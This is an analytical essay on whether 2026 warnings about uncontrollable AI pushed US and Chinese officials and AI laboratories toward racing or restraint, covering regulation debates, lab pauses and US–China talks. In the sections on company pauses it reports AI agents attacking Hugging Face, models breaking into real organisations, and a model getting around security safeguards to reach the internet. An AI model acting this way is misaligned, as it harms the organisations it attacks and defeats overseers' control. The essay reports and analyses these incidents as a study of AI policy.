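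A strike on a rival's data centres is unlikely for now, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and the strike might not destroy the rival's programme. The risk also depends on which part of a warning leaders believe. A president who thinks China is about to gain a permanent advantage has a motive to strike. So does one who thinks nobody could control the AI, but he could also make the obvious offer that both sides stop.

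### The race as an argument against regulation

A government could also race by removing safety rules, which costs it nothing up front. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that deregulation makes the country safer overall.

He thinks all three are false. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Against the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. Against the third, he argues that deregulation removes safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually against AI that nobody can control.

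The shrinking gap is less decisive than Abiri suggests. He infers that sacrificing safety gains only a few months' advantage, but somebody who fears China could infer that America has no time to spare. A country with a hypothetical two-year lead could pause for six months and stay ahead, while one with a three-month lead could not. The two readings differ on how much a brief Chinese lead would matter. Falling behind for a few months is tolerable if China's advantage would disappear as quickly as America's did, but not if the first country to reach some threshold stays ahead for good, as the dominance doctrine predicts.

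Abiri shows that the race argument is very common in Washington. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not impose European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and complained about a patchwork of proposed AI rules. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Democrats also said America had to stay ahead, but they were more likely to add that well-designed safeguards would help.

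Companies argued that government action against them would help Chinese competitors before they talked about extinction from AI. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg planned to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That argument had nothing to do with superintelligence, so companies would probably use it against AI rules even if nobody had ever warned about extinction.

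In a few cases, the same person makes both the warning and the race argument. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years, and also that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration rather than regulation. It could have that effect on a senator, but the published record doesn't show whether any senator acted on the warning or on the argument against a pause.

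The evidence is also mostly quotations in which politicians and companies give China as their reason for opposing rules, which doesn't show that the rules would have passed otherwise. The argument also doesn't always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, but the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

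A weaker form of the same pattern may exist in China. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a draft requirement for every generative AI service to get a licence in advance, apparently to support the industry, but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri's account of the Chinese rules contains no evidence that warnings about extinction influenced the change.

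### Officials who refused to slow down

Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

His reasoning fits the mechanism above, since he mentioned the rival and implied that AI would be enormously powerful, but didn't mention losing control of it. What he was responding to is unclear. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that no laboratory had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra the week before and announced a mathematical breakthrough on the day Bessent spoke. As a finance minister, Bessent could easily have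 been more impressed by the products than by the warnings.

Trump refused to slow down after Amodei's essay, as described earlier, and said again later that month that the country would not do so. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But he also said the technology had some bad elements and "we have to be careful".

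Neither man had changed his position much. Trump had cancelled his predecessor's AI safeguards in January 2025, long before Coxon or Amodei called for a slower pace, and his administration called its AI plan that year *Winning the Race*. The public statements of September largely repeat existing policy. They contain no evidence of acceleration, such as a new programme, a larger budget or a weaker safety rule adopted in response to the warnings.

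Some politicians moved away from racing, or at least cited a warning when asking for restraint. Cruz, who had wanted to outrace China in 2025, called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about humanity losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it, asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed, and called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Her statement links a specific warning to a specific demand, and nobody has shown such a link for Bessent or Trump, but she may already have wanted a ban. Politicians also have a reason to cite whatever supports their case, so an official whom a warning had persuaded to race might well cite only China.

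### Companies that slowed down

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies eventually signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. They wrote that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

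*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such statements that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Meta's position was also mixed, since in August Zuckerberg had written of the need to accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

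The pauses are better evidence because the companies had to give something up. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to stop. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

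OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident, or credible concern of one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Altman and Brockman replied the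 same day by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They also called for shared standards, so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing during Anthropic's delay, which would make up for part of the lost time. But he had moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, which suggests that the delay was not purely for publicity.

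These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused for weeks at a time, with no agreement that their rivals would wait. They may have believed they could keep their position through a short pause, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether either would stop for a year. Competition seems to have done more to shorten the pauses than to prevent them.

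### Were they responding to warnings or to incidents?

The order of events gives some support to the argument that public warnings are futile. The laboratories carried on after the 2023 pause letter, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped some training within weeks of its own agents breaking into another company. The break-in seems to have prompted a step that three years of public warnings had not.

| When in 2026 | Response | Reason given | More likely trigger |
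| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training | Attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
| Summer | Anthropic suspends risky evaluations and training environments | Safety and security | Incident |
| 8 September | Bessent rules out a pause | China won't pause | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | A model reached the internet without permission | Incident |
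| Late September | United States and China agree to hold talks on AI | Shared risks and misunderstandings | Unclear |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Self-policing | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | Possibly warnings |

The warnings may still have determined how seriously managers took the Hugging Face attack. Managers who had never heard of AI escaping human control might have treated it as a software fault, fixed it and gone on training. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal messages from July, which could show whether the people who ordered the pause talked about loss of control or about ordinary security and legal liability.

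Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a response to warnings alone, but other factors could explain it. Amodei has warned about AI for years, so he may have been acting on his own beliefs rather than on anything he heard from Coxon or the public. The delay also came eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, when it needed money less urgently. Earlier incidents could also have influenced him, even if no new one did.

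Some disclosures fall between a warning and an incident. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. The administration disliked regulation but became more involved after a company warned it of a danger and could prove it. This suggests that not every such message mainly advertises power, since an advertisement should have led the government to ask for more of the technology and fewer checks, though it may have wanted the technology as well.

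### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September, Trump and Xi agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't show that they had accepted Bostrom's argument. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

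Bessent described the talks in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that each side will have a direct channel for warning the other about serious AI incidents. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Rendall and colleagues recommend going further, with joint research on AI safety. They think this research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that it would make whoever deploys superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. They also want countries to share what they learn on their own, because neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised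 use of nuclear weapons.

Bessent had said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. That position is compatible with talks, which could eventually change his belief about what China would do. In the models of AI races, such a belief often decides whether a country races or holds back. So far, nothing Bessent has described would limit how fast either country develops AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions on its own. VOA points out that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".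 Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two governments were cooperating on safety while competing for the means to build AI.

September's warnings may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but leaders' summits take longer than two weeks to arrange, and the summer's incidents had already given both governments a reason to talk. It is just as hard to tell whether the warnings led to the White House accord of 29 September. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but the promises are voluntary. Such an accord could be a first step towards binding rules or a way to avoid them.

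Amodei now wants Congress to make such commitments compulsory and let states set stricter rules in most areas. He asked that companies assess risks before each new round of training and that independent reviewers test the models. Control of Congress is about to change, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. Anthropic's delay ends in January, but Amodei says he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress on security.
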